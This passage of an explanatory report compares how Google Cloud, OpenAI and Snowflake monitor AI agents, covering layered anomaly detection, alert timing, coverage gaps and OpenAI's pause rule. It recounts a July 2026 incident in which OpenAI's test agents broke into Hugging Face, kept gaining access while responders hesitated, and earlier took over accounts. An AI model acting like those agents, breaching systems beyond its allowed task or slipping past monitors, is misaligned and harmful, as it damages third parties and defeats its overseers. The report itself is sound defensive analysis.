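Google offers a similar detector for agents that its customers build. It was in private preview in September 2026, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. The first uses statistical and small machine-learning models to flag unusual sessions, the second analyzes the flagged sessions more thoroughly, and the third examines individual tool calls. The first layer resembles the learned profiles in the previous section, but the verdict on a flagged session comes from a language model that reads it.

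In one example, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. Pogorelec explains that this can count as unusual even without errors or an explicit breach of policy. Whether it is harmful depends on why the user wanted the catalogue. Each finding has a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions, and goes to the console where the customer's security team handles its other alerts.

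PYMNTS's *Google Brings All Enterprise AI Agent Tools Under One Roof*, from April 2026, described the detector as working "in real time". The documentation describes its assessments only as "near real-time", with no figure in seconds, and says the analysis runs separately from the agent to avoid slowing it down. The agent therefore doesn't wait for its current action to be assessed, though a finding can lead someone to stop the next one.

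The detector also covers only agents that run on Google's platform, use its development kit and record their inputs and outputs, and the customer has to switch the analysis on for each one. Agents that don't meet the technical requirements don't appear in the list of agents to enable, so a lack of alerts doesn't mean that all of a company's agents are behaving normally.

In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face intrusion, which its own agents carried out, OpenAI describes how it monitors its agents. The company had long monitored the coding agents its staff use, but had paid less attention to agents in research and testing. Since the intrusion, it has been extending the monitoring and aims to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools.

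OpenAI's monitors examine a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get around security controls. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a detection. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

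Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate "auto-review" mode that acts before harm occurs. A second model checks any tool call that needs elevated permissions, and either blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested from the July incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test without this protection.

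| | Snowflake | Google Cloud | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the monitor scores | Whole trajectories, with roles and permissions at the second stage | Sessions, then individual tool calls | Written reasoning, tool calls and sequences of activity |
| How soon | No figure for the live detector | "Near real-time" | Goal of 30 minutes from finding to notification |
| Who reviews | Security administrators | The customer's security team | Security and research staff |
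| Reported results | Four sets, with no miss rate | No accuracy figures in the documentation | Retrospective estimates for the July incident |

### From alert to action in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July. That was nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. The two companies' accounts show which signals came in and when people acted on them:

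| Date | Signal or event | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI reported a port sweep, a search for network services that accept connections | Responders linked it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after an internal service failed | Responders found a serious compromise and took the service offline, and testing resumed on 7 July |
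| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and contained it, but doesn't give the time of the first alert |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | OpenAI's security tool reported unusual activity by internal accounts | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
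| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that linked its agents to the attack | It informed Hugging Face |

The alert on 19 July was about later activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. Responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, and the agents gained further access during that time.

At Hugging Face, a language model separates real threats from noise in security signals, and a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. The attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that alerts could previously wait longer, although the disclosure doesn't confirm that one did. After the intrusion, language models also helped the company reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events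 in hours instead of days.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate was made in hindsight, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. Two weeks before the attack, responders traced suspicious activity to the right test and let it continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but port sweeps are normal in a test of hacking ability. The context that eliminated Snowflake's false alarms can also make a real warning sign look like authorised work.

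Under OpenAI's new rule, which reverses the default, staff must pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. If both 30-minute targets are met, the pause should come within an hour of a severe finding. According to the timeline, the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data was at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the agents first ran a command on one of its servers at 16:07. A pause an hour after the leak would have come too late to prevent it, but more than ten hours before that command.

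Under this rule, every uncertain alert stops somebody's research, so frequent false alarms would disrupt a lot of work. OpenAI's plan sets the time limits but doesn't report how often the monitors flag harmless runs. That frequency will largely determine whether staff can keep following the rule.

Other activity took much longer to discover. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that in September an independent researcher found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI had disclosed part of this in August, but the researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the probing went further than the company had described. They found no evidence that it led to a breach.
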